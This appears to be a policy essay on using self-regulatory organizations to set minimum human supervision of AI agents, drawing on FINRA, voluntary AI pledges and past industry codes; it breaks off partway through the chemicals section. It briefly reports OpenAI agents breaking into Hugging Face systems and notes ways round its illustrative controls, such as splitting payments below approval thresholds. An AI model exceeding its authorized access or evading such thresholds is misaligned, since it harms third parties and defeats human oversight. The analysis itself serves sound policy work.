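# Self-regulatory organizations as a model for minimum human supervision of AI agents

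## What is a self-regulatory organization, and what would a supervision minimum be?

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry. In the United States, the best-known ones work under a government agency that approves their rules and can overturn their decisions. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) polices stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) polices the power grid under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Congress has also used the model for futures trading and horse racing. Thomas (2026) argues in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that Congress chose this model because these industries are complex and change faster than a federal agency can keep up with.

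In 2026, AI companies and US officials began to discuss an SRO for AI, mostly as a body that would set tests for powerful models before release. An SRO might also set a supervision minimum for AI agents, meaning the least human supervision that every firm in an industry must provide for the agents it runs.

### The working parts of an SRO

A self-regulatory organization's power over its members depends mostly on compulsory membership, because a firm could otherwise escape the rules by leaving. The U.S. Code's *Registration and regulation of brokers and dealers* bars a registered broker-dealer (a firm that trades securities for customers or for itself) from trading unless it belongs to a registered securities association. The main exception covers firms that trade only on an exchange they belong to. Thomas (2026) points out in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each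 Other* that FINRA is the only such association open to broker-dealers. Under U.S. Code provisions on securities associations, FINRA must also let any registered broker-dealer join unless the firm's record disqualifies it.

For the electric grid, Congress reached the same result without requiring membership. The U.S. Code section on electric reliability binds "all users, owners and operators" of the bulk power system, so the duty depends on what a firm does. This approach may suit AI agents better. Many of the firms that run agents are banks, retailers or hospitals that would not think to join an AI industry body, but a duty tied to running agents would still cover them.

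FINRA gets most of its income from fees on member firms, fees for particular services and contracts with other regulators, according to FINRA's *2026 Industry Snapshot* (2026). Thomas puts its budget at $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's. Industry funding frees FINRA from yearly votes in Congress, but it also means that firms pay their own regulator, and the governance rules are partly a response to that. The statute requires at least one director who represents investors and issuers and has no tie to a broker. FINRA's board goes further, with 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

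An SRO drafts its own rules, and the agency decides whether they take effect. Under the U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, the SEC publishes each proposed rule for comment. It then has 45 days, extendable to 90, to approve the rule, reject it or open longer proceedings. If the SEC misses the deadline, the rule counts as approved. The SEC can also rewrite an SRO's rules on its own initiative. FERC has less power over NERC's standards. It can send one back or order NERC to propose one on a specific matter, but it does not write the text. Congress also limited what SRO rules can contain. A securities association may not fix commissions or minimum profits, and its rules may not burden competition more than their purpose requires. Without such limits, rivals who write rules together could easily become a cartel.

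The SRO also routinely inspects member firms, a process called examination. A new broker-dealer can expect its first inspection within six months of registration, though the SEC may delay it by up to six more months. If the SRO finds a violation, it can censure, fine, suspend or expel the firm or restrict its business, and it can bar individuals from working for any member. Expulsion is a much heavier penalty than in an ordinary trade association because a firm that needs membership to trade loses its business when it is expelled.

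A firm that objects to a penalty has 30 days to ask the SEC for review. The penalty stays in force during the review unless the SEC suspends it. The SEC can uphold the penalty, cancel it, or reduce it if it finds it excessive or oppressive. The firm can then go to a federal court. Horse racing has a similar appeals process. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Dynamics of Self Regulatory Adjudication* (2025) describes appeals that run from an arbitrator to the commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission.

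The SEC can also punish a member firm directly, without waiting for the SRO. If an SRO fails, without a reasonable excuse, to enforce its rules, the SEC can censure it, suspend or revoke its registration, or remove its officers. At least on paper, then, an SRO that is too lenient with its members risks being punished itself.

### Four arrangements, and who can punish whom

An SRO sits between looser and tighter ways of holding a firm to a standard.

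| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who can punish whom |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | The firm itself, or several firms together | No outside body can enforce the pledge. Customers, staff and the press can embarrass the firm. |
| Private standard enforced by contract | A powerful business partner or a group of them | The partner can penalise or cut off firms that signed the contract, and nobody else. |
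| Supervised SRO | The SRO, with agency approval | The SRO can punish any firm in the industry. The agency can punish the firm and the SRO. |
| Direct government regulation | A legislature or agency | The agency or a court can punish the firm. |

AI developers' own safety frameworks belong in the first row. Thomas objects that nothing stops a competitor from undercutting a company that spends more on safety. The standard example for the second row is the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which card networks impose on merchants by contract. A contract can put strong pressure on a firm, since few shops can do without card payments, but only to the extent that the firm needs its partner.

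These categories overlap in practice. The nuclear power industry has an SRO with no supervising agency, which puts it closer to the top of the table than a typical SRO. At the other end, the European Union's AI Act is direct regulation, but a private standards body whose members come largely from industry writes the technical standards that fill in its requirements.

The Act also shows that legal force alone does not produce a supervision minimum. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) examines the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, a category that excludes many agents. Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that people can oversee it, and to build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer, the business that uses the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign competent overseers and monitor the system. But on the paper's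 reading, nothing clearly obliges the deployer to carry out the measures the developer specified. The EU has also postponed these duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

### AI agents and the people who supervise them

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools, with little or no human input at each step. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a small case in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude had to choose stock, set prices and make a profit. It sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked. A later version, at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The losses came from a long series of actions rather than any single output, and somebody could have stopped each action.

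Human supervision of such a system takes three forms, which differ in when the person steps in.

Under *approval before action*, the agent proposes an action and a person accepts or rejects it. In March 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked the user by default before writing any file or running any command. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which announced an alternative that month, acknowledged that this default kept users from starting a large task and walking away.

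In *watching with power to stop*, the agent works without asking permission while a person follows along and can interrupt. Experienced Claude Code users tend to move towards this, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, letting the agent run for long stretches and interrupting when something looks odd.

*Review afterwards* means that a person reads the record once the work is done. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), tutors read logs of students' conversations with an AI system and gave feedback on its answers. The feedback can improve later answers, but the students have already read the earlier ones.

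Researchers often describe people as being in, on or over the loop, but the labels match these forms only roughly. For example, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses "over the loop" for people who set objectives and review overall performance, a broader role than reading individual actions.

The forms also fail differently. Work that needs approval stops when the approver is absent, so everyone notices. But agents that are only watched carry on as before when the watcher leaves, and nothing in their output shows that no one is watching. Timing can also turn one form into another unintentionally. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an agent that asks only after an irreversible step has notified the person but given them no control.

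Requiring a person to approve everything an agent does may not produce the strictest supervision. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe approval fatigue, in which people who face prompt after prompt stop paying attention to what they approve. They also argue that agents produce plans, tool calls and text faster than anyone can meaningfully check. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) similarly says that too many requests, or requests under time pressure, can make reviews worse. A sensible minimum therefore has to ration human attention. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends layering forms of supervision by stakes, with individual approval above a set value. Singapore's guidance for firms that deploy agents, summarised in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, likewise asks them to define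 significant checkpoints where a person must approve, but leaves the choice of checkpoints to each firm.

### An illustrative rule for agents that make payments

The following rule is invented, and no regulator has proposed it. It applies to any firm whose agents can send money.

- A person approves any payment above $10,000 before the agent sends it.
- A named supervisor watches at most 20 running agents and can stop any of them within a minute.
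- Each week the firm reviews two percent of the actions that nobody approved beforehand.
- The firm keeps logs for three years.

The requirement of a named supervisor reflects *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organisation must assign the role to particular people, train them, and make sure they understand the system well enough to see trouble and have the means to act on it. The numbers have no such support, and the figure of twenty is a guess. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that existing examples do not settle when a person should step in, especially where one person oversees many agents at once.

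Watching costs the most money. A firm with 1,000 agents running day and night would need 50 supervisors on duty at every hour. Since a week has 168 hours and a working week about 40, the firm would need 210 full-time staff, before allowing for holidays and illness. If each supervisor could watch 200 agents, it would need 21 full-time staff. Review is cheaper. If each agent takes 1,000 unapproved actions a week, the firm must check 20,000 of the million total. At three minutes each, that takes 1,000 hours a week, or 25 full-time staff.

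Requiring human approval slows work. An invoice that arrives on Friday evening waits until Monday unless someone is on shift. Software development gives a rough idea of what firms gain by removing such waits. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on several Claude Code plans. In this mode, Claude makes the permission decisions itself while automated safeguards check its actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, business users of the mode submit about 25 percent more code changes. The firms that switched may have been busier to begin with, so the mode probably doesn't account for the whole increase, but rivals that see the figure will still want to try it.

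Logs are cheap to store. Their main drawback for a firm is that they preserve a record of its mistakes for three years, during which an examiner or an opponent in a lawsuit can find them.

Customers cannot see these savings, because a payment looks the same to its recipient whether or not anyone watched it. The firm that cuts its supervisors from 210 to 21 can lower its prices at once, but it may be years before an agent does something expensive enough to show the difference.

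Even a firm that followed the rule exactly would miss some problems. The vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal* lost little more than $1,000 in total, so it would never have triggered the approval threshold. A two percent random sample has a one in fifty chance of catching any particular bad action, and an agent would have to repeat the same mistake 35 times before the sample was more likely than not to catch it at least once. An agent could pay a $30,000 bill in four parts of $7,500 without approval. An agent that made one payment a second, each just under the threshold, could send nearly $600,000 in the minute the supervisor has to stop it. A real rule would need to add up related payments and cap the total an agent can spend per minute, and someone would have to keep revising the figures.

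That leaves the questions of who could make such a rule bind every firm, including those that would gain most by ignoring it, and who could tell whether a firm had kept it. Binding every firm takes power over the deployers, who run the agents and pay the supervisors, and the AI Act does not clearly use that power even though a legislature passed it. Checking compliance may be harder, because the logs could look almost the same whether a supervisor read every request carefully or read none. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of the permission prompts they see, and Anthropic says most of those prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

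## Why do voluntary pledges weaken under competition?

When one firm cuts its supervisors and lowers its prices, its rivals must match those prices while still paying their own supervisors. An example with invented numbers shows how this pressure can lead firms to break a promise they all made sincerely.

### A two-firm example

Two firms sell the same payment service, and AI agents do most of the work. Every year, each firm either keeps or cuts its human supervision. The table shows their earnings in millions of dollars.

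| | Firm B keeps supervision | Firm B cuts supervision |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps supervision** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 5, B earns 13 |
| **Firm A cuts supervision** | A earns 13, B earns 5 | A earns 7, B earns 7 |

A firm that cuts supervision alone can charge less and take its rival's customers. If both firms cut it, neither gains customers, lower prices use up the savings, and both pay for more mistakes by unsupervised agents, so they end up with 7 each.

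If B keeps its supervisors, A earns 13 by cutting its own and 10 by keeping them. If B cuts, A earns 7 by cutting and 5 by keeping. A therefore earns more by cutting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both firms cut and earn 7, although each would earn 10 if both kept their supervisors. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A joint pledge doesn't help, because it changes none of these figures. Even a firm that wants to keep its word has a reason to cut if it doubts that its rival will do the same.

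A penalty does change the figures. What matters to a firm deciding whether to cut is the expected penalty:

expected penalty = chance of detection × fine

Cutting supervision gains a firm 3 if its rival keeps supervision and 2 if its rival also cuts. If the expected penalty for cutting is above 3, a firm does better by keeping supervision whatever its rival does. If the expected penalty is between 2 and 3, a firm still gains by cutting when its rival keeps supervision but loses by cutting when its rival cuts, so the likely result is that one firm supervises its agents and the other doesn't.

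If a regulator catches 25 percent of the firms that cut, the fine must be more than 12, because a quarter of 12 is 3. If it catches only 5 percent, the fine must be more than 60, which is six years of profit for an honest firm and may be more than a cheating firm can pay. Suppose the most it could pay is 13. A larger fine would bankrupt it but take no more money from it, so the regulator would have to catch more than 23 percent of offenders. Expulsion can deter more than a fine because it also takes away the profits of later years, but it too depends on catching the firm, and the logs may not show that it cut.

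### When firms keep their word without a regulator

The example covers a single year, but rivals usually compete for many. Suppose each firm keeps its supervisors until it finds the other cutting, and then cuts its own permanently. A firm that cheats gains 3 in the first year and loses 3 in every later year. It does better by keeping the pledge if a dollar next year is worth more than 50 cents to it today. If its rival takes three years to find out, the figure rises to about 79 cents. Most established firms value the future more highly than that, so on these numbers a pledge between two of them could last.

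AI companies may be less patient. A firm that sees an even chance of one company winning the market within a year has to halve the value it puts on later profits, so it values a dollar of them at less than 50 cents. Among the businesses that deploy agents, the bigger problem is that there are thousands of them. No single rival's retaliation would hurt a cheat much, and few would know whom to retaliate against. Retaliation would also be bad for everybody else, since firms punish each other by leaving more agents unsupervised.

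Customers could protect a pledge if they could see the supervision and would pay for it. Liability could also protect it, as a fine would, if a court can connect the harm to the firm and the firm can pay. Thomas argues that AI companies will discount the liability for a catastrophe because they expect to be unable to pay for one. That reason doesn't apply to harms small enough for them to pay for. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports a class action against OpenAI over an incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

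Firms in one industry also share a reputation. President Trump relied on this when he announced the voluntary accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026. He told reporters that the firms would be "policing each other" because their companies were at stake (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

A shared reputation gives firms a motive to police each other, but it may not stop any one of them from cutting supervision. Suppose that each firm that cuts supervision lowers both firms' earnings by 1 through lost trust. A firm that cuts alone earns 12, more than the 10 it would earn if neither cut. If its rival has already cut, it earns 5 by cutting and 4 by keeping supervision. Both firms therefore cut, and each earns 5 instead of the 7 it would have earned without the loss of trust. They would have good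 reason to want a regulator, and the nuclear power industry created its own after the accident at Three Mile Island.

### Pledges that were vague from the start

AI companies have publicly made safety pledges since 2023, and several of the pledges have disappointed outsiders. Competition does not explain every case, because some pledges required so little, or were so unclear, that a company had nothing definite to abandon.

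In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The commitments included letting outside experts test their models, protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), and reporting publicly what their models could and could not do. Commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any released at the time.

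*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses a detailed rubric to score all 16 companies' public disclosures against the eight commitments. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means that a company published nothing the scorers could credit. Companies have good reasons to keep their security arrangements private, so some of the 11 may have protected their model weights well. The scores also come from a single point in time and can't show whether a company kept a promise at first and dropped it when rivals pulled ahead. They are better evidence that the commitments gave outsiders too little to check.

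The next round of pledges was more specific. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to describe the risks the company would consider intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep those risks below its limits. Anyone could check whether a company had published its framework on time. But each company chose its own limits, so it could set lax ones and still comply.

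Most of the large American developers published a framework on time. Elon Musk's xAI published only a draft, then missed its own deadline for the final version, which it issued in August 2025.

A dispute over Google shows how competition and vague wording can together weaken a pledge. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer usually reports its safety tests, and published one about three weeks later. Google described the first release as experimental. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Competition may well have hurried the release. Google could defend itself because the companies had never settled whether the commitments covered experimental releases, and a company in a hurry will tend to take advantage of such ambiguity.

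The US government has since helped to write an arrangement that is even harder to check. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, describes a voluntary framework from August 2026 under which developers can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. The administration decided not to publish the framework. It reportedly covers models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either term. Because outsiders do not know the framework's terms, they could hardly accuse a company of breaking them.

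### Pledges that companies loosened because of rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic had made more specific promises in their own safety policies, and both later changed them with competitors explicitly in mind.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out what safeguards it needs before it releases a model with dangerous abilities. The clause lets OpenAI lower these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Its stated reason was that such a release would raise the danger to the world whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would achieve less. To use the clause, OpenAI must confirm that the rival has released such a system, announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic's policy had contained a similar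 exception since October 2024.

Such a clause partly resembles the strategy of keeping supervision until a rival cuts it. It could discourage a rival from cutting supervision if the rival benefited from OpenAI's caution and feared losing it. But if every developer adopted such a clause, each could cut its supervision to slightly above the level of the least careful developer.

Anthropic went further in early 2026 by dropping its commitment to pause training or delay release whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. The company had made that commitment in its 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The 2026 version relied more on publishing safety goals and regular risk reports. Thomas quotes the company as explaining that it saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

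This is the clearest case of competition weakening a pledge. The promise was specific and potentially very expensive, and Anthropic kept it in place for more than two years, then cited its rivals' behaviour as a reason for changing it. A company's own explanation deserves some suspicion, since blaming rivals sounds better than admitting that a promise would cost too much revenue. In the two-firm example, though, the two explanations are the same. Keeping the promise costs too much because the firm that keeps it earns 5 while its rival earns 13.

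OpenAI's safety testing is harder to judge. Thomas attributes its shorter pre-release testing to competition, while OpenAI said that automation had made testing more efficient. Both could be true. But Duball cites *New York Times* reporting that the company ignored security concerns staff had raised about its models months before the Hugging Face incident. Executives had asked for faster testing, according to emails the newspaper saw, and the tests went ahead without adequate security checks.

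### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed a new voluntary agreement with President Trump. Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Other accounts call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence.

The industry largely wrote the accord's text. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had the idea and circulated a draft, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch at which the others agreed to the accord, but neither company signed.

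The accord contains four commitments, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes in detail. It originally had no timetable, but on 3 December the companies agreed dates with the government (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

| Commitment | Dates agreed on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from accessing systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026. Have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. |
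| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026. |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. |
| An independent committee of the board that receives reports and makes sure the company fixes problems | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance by 31 January 2027. |

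The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text leaves open the possibility of making the commitments law later. For now, no company faces a penalty for ignoring them. Trump called the accord "morally binding" but opposes new federal legislation, and Congress remains divided over binding rules.

Five days after the signing, Trump created an AI task force and named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). Its vice chairs are Federal Trade Commission head Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

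*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI, which would end around mid-February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of its three subjects. The companies' January deadlines fall shortly before the task force is due to finish, which gives them some reason to look cooperative.

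The December dates make the accord easier to check, because on 1 January 2027 a journalist can ask each company whether it has hired an auditor. The quality of the audit will be harder to establish. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies promise only to "aim" for a board committee meeting. They also promise controls that monitor models "around critical areas", but the government and the companies have not yet fully defined these areas, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

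If the fine is zero, the formula above gives an expected penalty of zero even when detection is certain, so better detection achieves nothing on its own. A company that misses a date would still suffer some embarrassment, and might worry that Congress would respond with a law. It is unclear whether avoiding these is worth more to the company than what it saves by missing the date.

Breaking the accord may save companies little at first, and competition is unlikely to erode a commitment that adds almost no cost. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) observes that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised them before. The accord will be tested if an auditor or a board committee recommends delaying a profitable model while rivals release theirs, because it doesn't oblige a company to wait.

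The accord has a more basic gap in the supervision of agents. Its signatories are developers, and they committed to controls on their own models. A bank or retailer that runs agents has made no commitment, and none of the four commitments specifies how many people should watch those agents or which actions need approval.

### Pledges that companies kept, and restraint that nobody required

Companies have largely kept some of their promises. The White House commitments of July 2023 included one on sharing safety information, and five days later four of the signatories announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for work on the risks of advanced models. By April 2026, according to Thomas, every major developer except xAI had joined. Most of the leading companies also published the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul. These promises were fairly easy to keep, and anyone could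 see whether a company had kept them.

In several cases in 2026, companies gave up something valuable while their rivals carried on. These cases challenge the two-firm example more than promises that require little sacrifice. Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from public use because of safety concerns, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The company had dropped its guarantee only months earlier. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, the day before the White House lunch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing progress sometimes meant not training a model at all.

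On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No outside rule required the delay, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Six weeks is a real sacrifice in a market where a new model can overtake the leader within a month.

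These decisions count against the simplest version of the example, in which a firm cares only about this year's profit. Managers who believe their own warnings about AI may accept lower earnings to avoid a disaster. A company may also expect a serious accident to cost it more than a delay. And a company with a lead can wait a little without falling behind, until a rival catches up.

Still, each company chose when to stop and can choose when to resume. Each also announced its decision or acted publicly, so it could hope for some goodwill from customers, employees and officials. A payment firm gets no such goodwill for the supervisors it pays every week, because its customers never see them.

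## What happened to voluntary codes in film, comics, broadcasting, chemicals and nuclear power?

In the two-firm example, a promise to keep supervisors fails in the first year, but some real codes have lasted much longer. American film studios followed a strict private code for more than 30 years, and comic-book publishers kept one for 57, although no law required either. Firms obeyed mainly because middlemen refused to handle products that broke the rules.

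### Film

Hollywood's studios adopted the Motion Picture Production Code in 1930 to hold off government censors. State and city boards were already cutting films, and the Supreme Court had ruled in 1915 that the constitutional protection of free speech did not cover movies. Under the code, no film could "lower the moral standards of those who see it". It banned profanity, nudity, ridicule of the clergy, romance between black and white characters, and sympathetic portrayals of crime.

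For four years the studios behaved much as the two-firm example predicts. The Depression shrank cinema audiences, and studios competed for the remaining viewers with films about gangsters and sex. The office that reviewed scripts had little power over the studios. A studio could appeal the office's decision to a panel of producers from other studios, who knew they might soon want the same favour.

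In 1934 Catholic bishops organised the Legion of Decency, whose supporters pledged to stay away from offensive films. There were about 20 million Catholics in the country, so the studios took the threat seriously. They created the Production Code Administration under Joseph Breen, stopped rival producers from hearing appeals, and agreed not to release any film without the Administration's seal of approval. A studio that broke the agreement faced a $25,000 fine.

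The studios' ties to cinemas probably mattered more than the fine. In cities of more than 100,000 people, the five largest studios had ties to at least 70 percent of the first-run cinemas, where new films opened. Those cinemas would not show a film without a seal, so an independent producer who ignored Breen had few good places to show a film. Breen's staff also read scripts before filming began, when changes were still cheap.

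The studios lost this control for reasons unrelated to the code. In *United States v. Paramount Pictures* (1948), the Supreme Court found that the studios had broken antitrust law in how they distributed and exhibited films. The largest studios had to separate from their cinemas over the following years. The new owners were losing customers to television and had less reason to turn away a popular film. In *Burstyn v. Wilson* (1952), the Court held that the First Amendment protects films. This weakened the threat of government censorship that had led the studios to adopt the code.

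In 1953 United Artists, a distributor that owned no cinemas, tested the code by releasing *The Moon Is Blue*, a comedy that had been denied a seal for treating seduction lightly. The film made money. In 1955 United Artists released another film without a seal, *The Man with the Golden Arm*, in which Frank Sinatra plays a heroin addict. The industry relaxed its rule on drugs in 1956.

United Artists defied the code, like the competitor in the two-firm example, but it did so after cinemas were open to it. Studios had faced the same temptation since 1934 and had mostly resisted. The code loosened further in the 1960s, and in 1968 the industry replaced it with ratings. Ratings demand much less of studios, which can make almost any film if they accept the label.

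### Comics

Comic-book publishers announced their first code in 1948, but several of the largest never joined, and the code had little effect. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham published *Seduction of the Innocent*, which blamed comics for juvenile delinquency, and a Senate subcommittee held hearings on the subject. In response, the publishers adopted a much stricter code and created the Comics Code Authority to apply it.

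The Comics Code Authority's staff reviewed comics before publication. Good had to triumph over evil, criminals could not be sympathetic, and vampires, werewolves and ghouls could not appear. Publishers could not use the words "horror" or "terror" in a title. Approved comics carried a seal on the cover.

The seal mattered because many of the wholesalers who supplied newsstands refused comics without it. They feared protests and had no time to read every issue themselves. EC Comics, which published *Tales from the Crypt*, dropped its horror titles and soon had little left except *Mad*, which it turned into a magazine outside the code. But Dell, the largest comics publisher at the time, never joined and still sold its comics everywhere. Wholesalers only wanted the seal as assurance against complaints, and they already trusted Dell's Disney titles not to cause any.

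In 1971 the US health department asked Marvel's Stan Lee for a story warning readers about drugs. The Comics Code Authority refused its seal because the code did not allow drugs in a story for any purpose. Marvel published three issues of *The Amazing Spider-Man* without the seal, they sold well, and the publishers relaxed the rule within months. Marvel then resumed submitting its comics, and the code lasted another 40 years.

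Specialist comics shops, which spread from the 1970s, did more damage to the code. They served older readers, bought through their own distributors and did not care about the seal, so publishers could sell comics without it. Marvel left the code in 2001. DC and Archie, the last publishers to use the seal, dropped it in January 2011, when they had almost nothing to lose by leaving.

### Broadcasting

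The National Association of Broadcasters, the trade association for American radio and television stations, introduced its Television Code in 1952. The code restricted profanity, sex and detailed depictions of crime, and limited advertising. Judge Harold Greene (1982), in *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters*, recorded that over 65 percent of commercial television stations subscribed in 1978. Those stations accounted for about 85 percent of viewing.

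The formal penalty was mild. The NAB monitored its subscribers and could suspend one after a hearing, and a suspended station lost the right to display a "Seal of Good Practice". Stations had other reasons to comply. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which issues their licences, had noted with approval in several renewal decisions that a station kept to the code's advertising limits. The limits may also have made stations money, since advertising time sells for more when it is scarce. The NAB wrote in its manual that self-regulation "directly backstops sales departments' revenue producing".

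Government pressure on the code caused its first serious legal trouble. In 1975, with Congress complaining about violence on television, the FCC's chairman urged the networks to clean up early-evening programmes. The NAB then amended the code to reserve those hours for family viewing. Writers and producers sued, and in November 1976 a federal judge ruled that the FCC had violated the First Amendment by using a private code to get what it could not order directly. An appeals court set the ruling aside in 1979 because the FCC should have considered the complaint first. Greene notes that the NAB had made the code compulsory for members in April 1976. It became voluntary again in February 1977, three months after the judge's ruling.

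The U.S. Department of Justice (1979) brought the case that ended the code. It sued the NAB under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, over three kinds of advertising rule:

- Stations affiliated with a network could show 9.5 minutes of commercials per hour in prime time and 16 minutes at other times.
- Those stations could interrupt a prime-time programme four times an hour, with at most five announcements in a row.
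- No commercial shorter than 60 seconds could advertise two or more products.

In March 1982, Greene ruled without a trial that the last of these rules was illegal. It required an advertiser with two products to buy 60 seconds even if 30 would do, which could add more than $100,000 to the price on a popular programme. The rule hurt small companies most, since they could not add a new product to a commercial they were already paying for. Greene left the rules on advertising time and interruptions for trial, because it was unclear whether they or other features of television limited the supply of advertising.

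The NAB argued that the code was voluntary. Greene rejected this because the association monitored stations, threatened to suspend them, and had said elsewhere that national advertisers needed to comply to get onto the networks. The NAB also argued that the limits protected viewers from too much advertising. Greene considered this legally irrelevant because Congress had already decided that competition served the public interest and only Congress could make exceptions.

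The NAB settled before the trial and agreed to drop all three kinds of rule. Action for Children's Television, a campaign group, asked the court to save the limits on advertising to children. In his November 1982 opinion approving the settlement, *United States v. National Ass'n of Broadcasters*, Greene expressed sympathy but refused, and suggested that the FCC could deal with the matter. In the Children's Television Act of 1990, Congress capped commercials in children's programmes at 10.5 minutes an hour on weekends and 12 on weekdays.

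The lawsuit did not challenge most of the code. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1982) said the settlement would not affect its many other provisions, and the NAB could have kept its rules on programme content. The NAB still abandoned the whole code in 1983. Whether AI companies would run a similar risk by agreeing on supervision depends on their legal authority, but the NAB's experience suggests that good intentions would not protect them.

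### Chemicals

Chemical companies had no equivalent of the studios' cinemas. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and surveys showed that the public blamed the whole industry. The industry's Responsible Care programme began in Canada in the mid-1980s, and the US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted it in 1989. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that people distrust or regard as unsafe. According to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of Responsible Care by 2000.

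Every member of the US association had to accept ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what companies had to manage but set no performance targets. Each company had to keep reducing its waste, for instance, but chose its own target, much as AI companies chose their own risk limits after the Seoul summit. Each year the company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, with no outside check required.

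The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but in the programme's first decade it never did. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason, since it often limits how far competitors can punish each other.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They could do so because federal law has required American factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals since 1987. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, including three years before the programme started. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members, but these were large and owned about a third of the plants.

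The study weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. It then compared each plant with others of the same type in the same year:

relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a plant of that size and type

A firm improved on this measure only if it cut its emissions faster than similar plants did.

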